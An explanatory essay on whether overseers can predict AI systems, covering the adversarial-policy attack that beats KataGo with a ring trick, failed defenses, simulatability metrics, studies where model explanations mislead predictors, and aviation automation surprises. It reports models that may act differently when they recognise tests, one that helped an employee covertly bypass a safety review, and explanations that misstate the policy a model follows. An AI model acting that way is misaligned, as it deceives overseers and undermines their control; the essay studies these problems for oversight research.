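A student can match AlphaZero's move without knowing why it works. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose the game if the pawn were not on h6. A student who had only noticed that AlphaZero tends to put the bishop on g5 would get the puzzle right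 but would not know when to give up the queen.

In the 2023 version, the researchers tried to check the grandmasters' reasoning by marking a right move as incorrect if the written comments gave the wrong reason. The score is therefore somewhat stricter than a count of matching moves. Some grandmasters still found the right move but missed its finer points. A counterfactual question, such as whether AlphaZero would still sacrifice the queen if the pawn had not moved, could test their reasoning more directly.

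Even a student who understood all of AlphaZero's reasons might not know when AlphaZero is wrong. The study could not test this because it scored answers against AlphaZero's own moves. A grandmaster who found a flaw in one of those moves and played a better one would have failed the puzzle.

### KataGo's blind spot

The bound depends on the teacher's own loss, ε, which can be large in some kinds of position even when the teacher is very strong. A well-studied example is Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the attacker, entirely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training took.

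The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million steps, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. But the attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

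A student who could predict every move KataGo makes, including in these games, would score 100% on a simulation test. If the student also played those moves, a would be 1 and the student's loss would equal KataGo's. The student would be very hard to beat in ordinary games but would lose almost every game against the attacker. A student who had also learned to judge positions as KataGo does would be confident of winning until it was too late to avoid defeat. A test made up of ordinary games would not reveal the weakness against the attacker or the misplaced confidence.

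Prediction can still help find such a flaw. The attacker chooses its moves with a search that uses KataGo's network to forecast the replies. It can turn those forecasts into wins because it learns from the final result of each game, which the rules of Go decide regardless of KataGo's evaluation. The attacker is like an overseer who can predict an agent and also has an independent way to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

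The forecast didn't need to be very accurate either. The standard attacker predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search ahead, but it does. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that simulated KataGo's search exactly. It did no better in the range they could compare, up to 128 search steps, although there were signs that it might help against deeper search. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied records of the attacker's games and learned the trick, which relies on one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. The expert could then use it without a computer's help or a move-by-move forecast, and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

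A weak player should almost never veto a strong one's moves, but the ring attack on KataGo is an exception. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can easily tell novices how to defend against this attack. A novice who had learned this one lesson and could overrule KataGo would have good reason to do so when a ring began to form.

The study's main purpose was to find out whether KataGo could be made safe from such attacks. It tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already begun to start a small share of training games from positions that arise in the attack. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defended version of KataGo took turns training against each other. Finally, they trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the flaw came from the type that KataGo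 uses. They then trained new attackers against each:

| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organization behind the study. The rows show that every defended program remained vulnerable at settings where it plays at or above the level of top humans. As of the study's January 2025 version, none of the three defenses had withstood newly trained attackers. The rows aren't a fair ranking of the defenses, because the attackers and the strength of the programs differed.

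Blocking known attacks was much easier. After its nine rounds, the defended version of KataGo beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But it failed again when new attackers used rings of slightly different shapes and sizes. One attacker exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched further.

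Humans find the various rings about equally easy to defend against. This suggests testing people who have learned about a system's failures on new variants, to see whether they understand what makes a ring vulnerable. If a test uses only the examples from their training, they can pass by remembering them, much as the defended KataGo did.

Wang and colleagues report that another team beat a replica of AlphaZero at Go in 65% of games at 800 search steps. A program's success in ordinary play is therefore weak evidence that its choices can safely be treated as correct in unusual positions. The Go results don't show that AlphaZero has a similar flaw in chess or that the grandmasters learned anything false.

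### Planning with a model, then working alone

One way to avoid this problem is to score people on something other than whether they match the teacher's choices. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) did this with 118 people. Each person first discussed with a language model how to solve a problem, then had to carry out a solution alone. Their success therefore depended on what they could do with the ideas without the model, and being able to predict the model's answer would not by itself have helped them. If the discussion had led someone to a bad plan, agreeing with the model would have lowered their score.

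More capable models generally led to better results, but the relationship between a model's benchmark performance and people's results was inconsistent, with some large outliers. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability, which developers would have to train for specifically. An overseer therefore can't assume they have learned a lot from a model just because it is very capable. The chess research is consistent with this, since Schut and colleagues had to discard almost everything they extracted from AlphaZero to find concepts worth teaching.

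Independent performance is closer than agreement to what an overseer needs. If the developer in the database example planned a migration with her coding agent and then wrote one herself that kept the names, she would show that she knows how to rename a field safely. She would probably notice if the agent later proposed dropping the column.

A person may still have one skill without the other. Someone may carry out a sound plan step by step without knowing which steps are essential, and someone else may recognize a dangerous solution without being able to write a working one. The two-phase design measures whether people can solve the problem, but participants do not have to accept or reject a solution from the model. A third phase could show people a mixture of the model's good and bad solutions to similar problems and have them decide which to allow.

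### Asking what a robot values

Some researchers try to teach people a robot's objective. In these studies, the objective is a reward function, a formula that assigns points to what happens, and the robot acts to get the highest total. A person who knew the formula could in principle work out what the robot would do in a new situation, so researchers often test people's knowledge of the objective by asking them to predict the robot's behavior.

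Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught people by showing them examples of a robot's behavior, then asked them to predict what it would do in new settings. One of their robots delivers packages on a grid. It loses 1 point for every step and 3 for going through mud. Suppose an observer knows that steps cost 1 point but doesn't know the penalty for mud, m:

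1. The robot takes two extra steps to avoid a muddy square. The observer can infer that m is at least 2.
2. In another setting, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, and the robot goes through it. The observer can infer that m is at most 4.

Every value from 2 to 4 fits both demonstrations. Lee and colleagues use the term "behavior equivalence class" for the set of reward functions under which a demonstration would still be the best behavior. A good demonstration leaves a small class, so they try to choose demonstrations that will surprise the learner, since those rule out the most reward functions.

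Now suppose the observer settles on 2.5, when the true value is 3. A detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps, so when the choice is between one muddy square and a detour, both values lead to the same prediction that the robot will accept two extra steps but not four or more. The observer would score 100% on any number of such tests. The error would show only in a different kind of case, such as a choice between three muddy squares and a detour of eight extra steps. The observer would expect the robot to go through the mud, counting it as 7.5 steps, but the robot would take the detour because it counts the mud as 9.

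That mistake is minor, but two objectives that fit the same behavior can differ in much more important ways. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied a simple world in which an agent earns a point for reaching a goal square. They trained a neural network to reproduce the reward, but it learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible. The two rules nearly always agreed in the training world, because an agent standing on the goal hides it from view. Agents trained on the false reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a second world with two goals.

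Michaud and colleagues also describe a third world, which they didn't build, where the difference would be disastrous. It contains an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the false reward would have an incentive to head for that object and would earn nothing by the true reward. A person could have predicted the agent correctly in both of the original worlds while believing that it wanted to reach the goal. Relying on those correct predictions, they could wrongly decide to release the agent in the third world.

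The researchers found the false rule by examining the reward function directly. They measured which parts of the image affected its output, then tested it on images they had made by hand. The output was close to 1 when they erased the goal, and close to 0 when they added a second goal, even though the agent had just reached a goal. They argue that an objective may be easier to understand than the behavior it produces, citing Yudkowsky's airport example.

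Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, wanted to test both kinds of knowledge. Some earlier studies had relied mainly on behavior. Huang and colleagues, for example, asked people in 2019 to identify the best path for an agent after watching it, while another study from that year combined predictions with an open question about how the agent made decisions. Sanneman and Shah proposed four assessments:

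- **Free response.** People say in their own words what the robot takes into account and how important each factor is.
- **Feature selection.** People choose the relevant factors from a list that includes false ones, and give each a weight.
- **Preference questions.** People see several possible paths and pick the one that is best by the robot's objective.
- **Best demonstration.** People produce the path they think is best by that objective.

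In the first two, people answer direct questions about the robot's objective. Both use the same score, which is the number of factors and rankings that the person's answer shares with the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the objective includes mud and steps and ranks mud as more important, the correct answer has three items, the two factors and their ranking. A person who named both factors but reversed the ranking would match two of the four items that appear in either answer and score 50%.

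The other two ask about behavior. Preference questions use the share of correct answers, and the researchers planned to choose paths that would reveal as much as possible about what the person believes. For a demonstration, the score is

1 − (R* − R_H) / R*

where R* is the total reward for the best path and R_H the total for the person's path. This has an advantage over counting matches with AlphaZero's moves, because a different path that is just as good gets full marks. (The formula works only if R* is positive. If the best path scores −5, a worse one that scores −8 would get 1.6.)

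Sanneman and Shah also proposed adding all four scores together with equal weight. The total could hide the information most useful to an overseer. Someone who knew the robot's factors and weights but couldn't work out a path might get the same total as someone who could copy its paths but didn't know its factors or weights. The first person might spot an objective they disagreed with before the robot had done anything wrong, while the second would be better able to predict what it will do on a familiar route.

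The paper proposes an experiment and doesn't report results, but Lee and colleagues' study shows that the choice of test cases can change which teaching method looks best. They compared demonstrations chosen with and without a model of the learner's beliefs. Using the model lowered people's prediction scores on easy cases and raised them on difficult ones, so the average score would depend on the mix of cases in the test.

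Behavior questions can reveal a person's false belief about an objective if they include cases where the false objective and the true one would lead to different behavior. For the agent in the simple world, a question about the goal-removing object would be such a case. But to write that question, the tester must already suspect what the false objective might be. Direct questions about the objective avoid this difficulty when it is a short list of weighted factors, the only kind Sanneman and Shah consider. They note that people may be unable to answer directly when a system's features make no sense to them, as can happen with neural networks.

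Knowing that KataGo's objective is to win at Go would not have protected anyone who relied on the system. A person could give the top rating to every statement of that objective and still not know that KataGo failed to detect when a ring of its own stones was about to be captured.

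## Tests that use language models as the predictor

Prediction tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the predictor. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, an early example that used explanations in ordinary language, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a small language model to predict another model's answers from the question and the explanation. They also ran two experiments with people to check that the small model was a reasonable substitute for human predictors. A machine predictor can process thousands of cases. Developers can also use its success to train the model being predicted, by rewarding explanations that make that model easier to predict.

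Tests cost much less when a language model makes the predictions instead of people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of explaining text classifiers through "concepts", which are patterns in a classifier's activations that researchers describe with a few words. GPT-4o-mini made the predictions in 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. Colin and colleagues estimated that a test with people costs about $50, so the same number of tests would cost more than $1.2 million, although many of the settings differed only in details such as the choice of examples.

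The same explanation method ranked first with three language models as predictors, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank the methods the same way. These scores measure how well a language model can use an explanation, and a human overseer may find the same explanation more or less useful.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a large test of this kind on models' explanations of their own answers. In this counterfactual test, a second model predicts how the first will answer a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers' measure is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

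NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanations and A₁ is its accuracy with them. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, so the number of wrong predictions fell by a third. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is a smaller gain in accuracy but gives an NSG of 0.5. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

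The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Six of the datasets contain records about people, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Each pair of these questions came from two real records that differed in at most two features. Some earlier studies had instead inserted random words or let a model invent the variations, which could produce medically impossible patients. The seventh dataset contains moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Five language models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

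Explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest models wrote the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. The average NSG was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas.

No explanation could have brought the NSG to 100%, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest achievable NSG for two models by asking them the same questions many times. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for predictors that read its explanations. Variation in the model's answers therefore doesn't explain most of the errors those predictors still made.

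Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

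Both of GPT-5.2's choices spared the women. An overseer who accepted the stated principle and let the system handle such cases would have approved a policy the system did not follow.

An average gain can hide harm of this sort. Suppose explanations correct 14 of an overseer's 100 forecasts and make 4 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 70% to 80%. If each corrected forecast gains 1 and each new error leads the overseer to permit a harmful action that loses 20, the explanations produce a net loss of 66. Mayne and colleagues describe the NSG as an average-case measure and warn that it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

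### Learning about the model or about the question

A predictor that does better with an explanation may have learned about the model that wrote the explanation, or only about the question. To distinguish these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the best models in the GPT-5 family, the NSG fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, the replacement explanations preserved 88% to 95% of the gain.

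Most of the improvement came from information that another model could provide just as well. The researchers emphasize the rest, which they take as evidence that models know something about themselves that an outside model can't supply. That is a reasonable reading, since the drop was consistent across model families.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar pattern for reading comprehension. A language model predicted how three small models would answer a second question about a passage. When it saw the step-by-step reasoning that one of them, Llama-3-8B, had written, it predicted Llama's exact answers 24.0 points more often. The same reasoning raised its accuracy on the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, about 90% of the 20.3-point gain from those models' own reasoning.

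One passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine, and the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, the predictor predicted that the AI would answer 1890. The reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Eastern office, and with it the predictor correctly switched to predicting no answer. That fact about the passage would help it predict any careful reader's answer.

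Such a fact might be more useful to an overseer than knowledge of the model's habits, because the overseer could check the answer against the passage. But a simulation score would rise just as much if the reasoning contained a mistake that led the predictor to the same wrong answer as the model.

### Unexpected behavior in realistic conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, got much less encouraging results with harder material. They built an automated system that searches models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behavior. It then reruns the model on edited versions of the prompt to find out what caused the behavior.

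In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names apparently caused the mistake.

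A predictor in this study reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then judges whether the edit would substantially change the behavior. Someone who knew that Gemma is easily misled by names could predict the effect of renaming the inputs and guess where it might make similar mistakes. But a reader has to do the arithmetic to notice that Gemma's description was wrong, and that requires no knowledge of Gemma.

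Karvonen and colleagues first tested three tools that translate a model's internal activations into something readable. From the conversation alone, the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked a prompt edit that affected the model's behavior above one that didn't about 81% of the time. None of the tools improved on this, and one lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 79% to 65%. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior but rarely stated that one had caused the other, so the predictor still had to guess at the connection.

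The researchers then tested models' explanations of their own behavior, using five predictors that ranged from a small Gemma model to Opus 4.8. Explanations from two ordinary Qwen models did not improve the predictions. The researchers then trained both Qwen models to write explanations that list causes and the experiments supporting them, like those the researchers' own system had produced. The trained models' explanations improved the weakest predictors' predictions but made the strongest predictors' worse.

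Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to confident, specific statements that were often wrong. In a separate test that supports this, users stated an opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, and the models then gave their own verdict. The smaller of the two trained models attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of cases where it had made no difference. Believing such an explanation could reduce a strong predictor's accuracy more than a weak one's, because the strong predictor could already interpret the conversation well.

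The results probably differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the material differs, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A patient's record contains only a few features, so an explanation that names the important ones covers much of what could change. In a long conversation, the cause of a behavior might be a single word that nobody would think to mention. The search also selected behavior that was surprising. Overseers are likely to need the most help with surprising behavior, so the negative result matters to them even if explanations work well in simpler cases.

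Some of the causes would have been useful to know before granting an agent access. One model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review because a line in its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". An overseer who learned this could remove the line before the agent started work.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can try such an edit instead of predicting its effect. An overseer considering advance delegation can also try out the cases they think of. Prediction remains useful for questions that no simple experiment can settle, and Karvonen and colleagues regard their test as a stand-in for those questions.

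### People and models with the same explanations

Hong and Roth's study is a useful check on machine predictors because it also tested people. They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations made the participants feel much better able to predict the model, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance.

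Language models appeared to benefit far more from explanations than people did. The weaker of the two models tested as predictors gained about 30 points and the stronger about 15. These averages also included explanations from two other models, so the comparison with people isn't exact.

Part of the language models' gain may also come from explanations making them more willing to answer. People had to guess every time, but the researchers report how often the models guessed, which suggests that the models could decline. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, which is worse than flipping a coin. Merely answering more often would have raised its score.

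On the questions that people answered, the machine's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Machine predictors might still rank explanations in roughly the same order as people, but this study gives little reason to trust them as a substitute for any individual overseer.

A persuasive detail in an explanation can mislead the person making the prediction. One participant noted that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The comparison was relevant to the subject but didn't determine the model's next answer.

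### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

When a model is usually right, a predictor can score well by working out the right answers and ignoring the model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. A predictor that predicts the correct answer to each question scores 95% but foresees none of the 50 errors. A second predictor foresees 40 of the errors but also wrongly expects errors on 50 of the questions the model gets right, so it predicts 900 + 40 = 940 answers correctly and scores 94%.

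| Predictor | Correct on the model's 950 right answers | Correct on its 50 errors | Ordinary score | Score on balanced items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the right answer | 950 | 0 | 95% | 50% |
| Foresees most errors, with some false alarms | 900 | 40 | 94% | 87% |

The ordinary score puts the person who foresees no errors slightly ahead. In general, the score is

c × p + (1 − c) × q

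where c is the share of questions the model gets right, p is the predictor's accuracy on those questions, and q is its accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong. When c is 0.95, the predictor's ability to foresee errors hardly affects the result. Balancing the items, as Hase and Bansal did in their test with people, sets c to 0.5 and gives q as much weight as p.

The person who always predicts that the model will answer correctly would make an excellent reviewer, since they could catch all 50 errors once they saw the model's output. If the same person had to decide in advance how much access to give the agent, they would expect it to do everything correctly and might grant it too much.

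*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* presents evidence that language models often predict in this way. The researchers asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on balanced items. In one version of the test, the models received only a description of the task and the names of the possible classes, with no examples of the classifier's behavior and no explanations. They still scored above 70% on several datasets.

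Knowing the right answers can't fully explain this, because the classifier got half the items wrong, so always giving the right answer would score only 50%. To reach 70%, the predictors must have given the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of its errors, even if they matched it on every item it got right (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The dataset's official answer may have been wrong or debatable in some of these cases, but in the others the predictors presumably made the same mistake as the classifier.

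Shared mistakes are a serious problem when the score is used to choose an overseer. A reviewer who gives the same wrong answers as the classifier will predict it well and approve those answers. Balancing the items stops predictors from gaining credit by knowing the right answer, but they can still gain it by making the same mistakes as the classifier. If researchers also asked predictors for the right answer to each question, they could tell whether a predictor had foreseen an error or made it too.

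Adding examples and explanations changed few of the predictions. On movie reviews, the predictions matched the right answer nearly 100% of the time in every version of the test. The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. One method explained how a classifier distinguished dentists from physicians and surgeons by associating dentists with "teeth" and "D.D.S.", and another offered words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Predictors scored 71.2% with either. Explicitly instructing them to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

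Explanations helped most when the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance. This would be expected if predictors rely on their own answer whenever they have a clear one, but the researchers call this shortcut only a hypothesis. The explanations may have contained little that the predictors didn't already know, and small changes in the score don't prove that the predictors ignored the explanations. The predictors were also fairly small models that answered without a reasoning stage, so more capable ones may behave differently.

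### Hidden labels and leaked answers

Poché and colleagues had already suspected this shortcut in their 2025 study and tried to block it by hiding the class names. Instead of "surgeon" and "dentist", the predictor had to choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1". Because these labels didn't identify the professions, it could no longer answer from general knowledge. Explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores when the real names were shown, but clearly improved them when the names were hidden.

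However, the gain may have come from decoding the labels. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* introduced an explanation that only links each hidden label to its real name, such as "Class_0" to "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier makes decisions, yet it beat every real explanation method. Once a predictor knows what the labels mean, it can go back to solving the task itself. Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a phrase such as "operates on patients" would still identify the class. The researchers recommend including this kind of explanation in every test with hidden labels, to show how much of the score could come from revealing the labels alone.

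An explanation can also reveal the output it is supposed to explain. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the question is what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and one of the possible answers is "exhaustion". The explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A predictor can choose the right option from that sentence without reading the question. A leak like this makes the predictor's score hard to interpret, but it doesn't make the explanation bad. The researchers estimate that even explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

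Their solution was to divide the cases by whether the predictor could identify the output from the explanation alone. They measured the gain in accuracy within each group and averaged the two gains:

LAS = ½ × (gain in leaking cases + gain in other cases)

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) measures how much explanations raise the predictor's accuracy, weighting the average gain from those that leak the output equally with the average gain from those that don't. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the output and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 10 don't raise it at all. The ordinary gain is 27 points, but the LAS is 15. If the other 10 raised accuracy by 20 points instead, the ordinary gain would rise only to 29 points, but the LAS would rise to 25.

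When an overseer approves outputs case by case, an explanation is useful only for what it adds to the output they can already see. The adjustment gives that added information more weight, but still measures it by how well it predicts the output.

### Using one explanation for different tasks

The information that helps someone predict a model may differ from the information they need for another task. In 2022, Valerie Chen and colleagues introduced SimEvals, a method that trains a separate algorithm for each task, such as predicting a model's output or finding a bug, and gives it the same information a person would see. How well the algorithm does on new cases indicates how useful that information is for that task.

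Lukassen and colleagues used language models as readers to compare several tasks. Their forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use from its use in earlier weeks, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of its forecasts, based on a list of how much each input had contributed. The same two models then acted as readers, with and without the explanations.

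In a counterfactual test, the researchers changed the three inputs that had most influenced a forecast, and the readers predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. They were right 53.3% of the time without explanations and 57.9% with them, a difference that could be chance. In another task, the readers estimated the size of the model's error. The researchers call this forward simulation, although the readers were judging the model's accuracy, not predicting its output. The task is therefore closer to what an overseer needs to know, but explanations didn't help here either. The readers were right 41.7% of the time without them and 39.2% with them.

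The effect was clearest when the researchers corrupted the inputs. They made recent electricity use look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, which made the forecasts unreliable. Readers without explanations flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable, compared with 15% for readers with explanations. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the false numbers, which seems to have made the forecasts look sensible.

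A reader has to know roughly how much electricity a household uses in winter to notice that the inputs are wrong, because even an accurate account of the model's calculation won't show the error.

The explanations also seemed to raise the readers' confidence regardless of content. The readers were about as confident when the researchers attached an explanation to the wrong week as when they attached it to the right one. These readers were language models now well behind the best available, tested on forecasts for only 60 weeks in one household, so the effects may differ in size for people or newer models.

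### From test answers to decisions

Even an accurate forecast may apply only to a model's behavior during tests. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that the models knew they were being tested. A model may also recognize a test without saying so, and Karvonen and colleagues note that developers who look for this unstated recognition have no known right answer to check their findings against. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, an overseer could have perfect predictions of its test behavior and still be wrong about what it will do in actual use.

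There is now good evidence that models' explanations can improve predictions of their answers to short, structured questions, though apparently not in all realistic conversations. Few studies with machine predictors have tested whether explanations also make readers better at judging those answers, so this is mostly unknown. Researchers could test it fairly easily, because most of the datasets that Mayne and colleagues used include the right answers. They could show the same predictors each model's answer and ask whether it is correct, both before and after the predictors read the explanation, then repeat the test with a smaller group of people. An explanation that improved predictions but not judgments of correctness might help an expert decide what to delegate, but it would be of little use to someone reviewing the answers one at a time.

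## Evidence from operators of automated systems

Airline pilots usually know what a safe flight looks like, but they don't always know what the autopilot will do next. Minute by minute, they must decide whether to leave it in control. This is advance delegation by an overseer with good task knowledge. According to the formal account, a forecast can be valuable in this situation.

### Surprises in the cockpit

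The flight management system on a modern airliner can follow a planned route and control the aircraft's altitude and speed. It has many modes, which determine what it controls and which targets it follows. It sometimes changes modes without a command from the pilot. For example, if a pilot sets too steep a climb, the system may switch to a mode that protects the airspeed, and the rate of climb can change sharply. Pilots have mode awareness when they know which mode is active and can anticipate what the system will do. Without it, they risk an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something they didn't expect.

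*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reproduces some of the survey results. Among volunteers with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed 757 and 767 pilots at another airline about a decade later and got very similar answers (*Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*). They also found that pilots felt more comfortable with the automation as they gained experience.

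Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire about the surprises to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Twenty-eight reports were about mode changes the pilots hadn't commanded. Another 25 came from pilots who couldn't picture the descent path the system had calculated, so they sometimes couldn't anticipate what the system would do to stay on it.

In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew hadn't updated the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path. The pilots knew they needed to descend, but they hadn't foreseen that the old cruise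 altitude would stop the computer from starting the descent.

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots individually on a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience of flying the 737-300 on regular routes, and six were finishing their training on it. Few had trouble with routine tasks. But only five could name both of the main autothrottle indications that would appear during takeoff. (The autothrottle is the part of the system that controls engine thrust.)

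One question tested a decision that depended on this knowledge. The researchers asked each pilot how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle will push the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. The results give these counts:

| | Disconnected the autothrottle | Left out that step |
|---|---|---|
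| **Understood what the autothrottle would do** | 3 | 3 |
| **Didn't fully understand it** | 1 | 13 |

Pilots who could predict the autothrottle's behavior were more likely to get the procedure right, although the numbers are very small. Prediction wasn't sufficient, since three pilots knew how the autothrottle worked but didn't apply that knowledge, which Sarter and Woods call "inert knowledge". It wasn't necessary either, since one pilot disconnected the autothrottle thinking this was standard procedure, without knowing what would happen otherwise. However, the pilots were describing the procedure rather than carrying it out, and some might have held the levers back by hand in a real emergency.

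Experience helped less with prediction than one might expect. The experienced pilots had flown about 1,000 hours on average in highly automated aircraft, but they did much better than the trainees on only three tasks. They were better at fitting the level of automation to the situation. When they had to join a new course soon after takeoff, 13 of the 14 chose a simple mode they could set quickly, while five of the six trainees chose one that required typing into the computer at low altitude. At 29,000 feet, where they had more time, most of the experienced pilots programmed the computer. They had learned something about when to delegate to the system, even though they had not learned everything it would do.

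Some of the pilots hadn't known about the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that surveys understate the problem because pilots can be unaware of such gaps and can avoid the modes they understand poorly.

### A throttle that stopped controlling speed

A similar gap contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in 2013. During the approach, the pilots inadvertently put the autothrottle into "hold" mode, in which it no longer corrected the airspeed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). KQED reported that the airline said the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft flying fast enough.

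The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control as part of the probable cause, along with poor management of the descent and inadequate monitoring of airspeed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The board also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately, which made an error about its mode more likely.

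If the crew had correctly predicted what the autothrottle would do, they would probably have added thrust earlier. But they could also have noticed the falling airspeed on their instruments, whatever they believed about the autothrottle. The board also criticized them for waiting to abandon the landing even after they knew the aircraft was too low and too slow. Asiana had an interest in blaming the aircraft's design for the crash, so its account of what the pilots believed deserves some caution.

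### Three levels of situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies human factors, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. On Flight 214, the crew needed all three for both the autothrottle and the aircraft:

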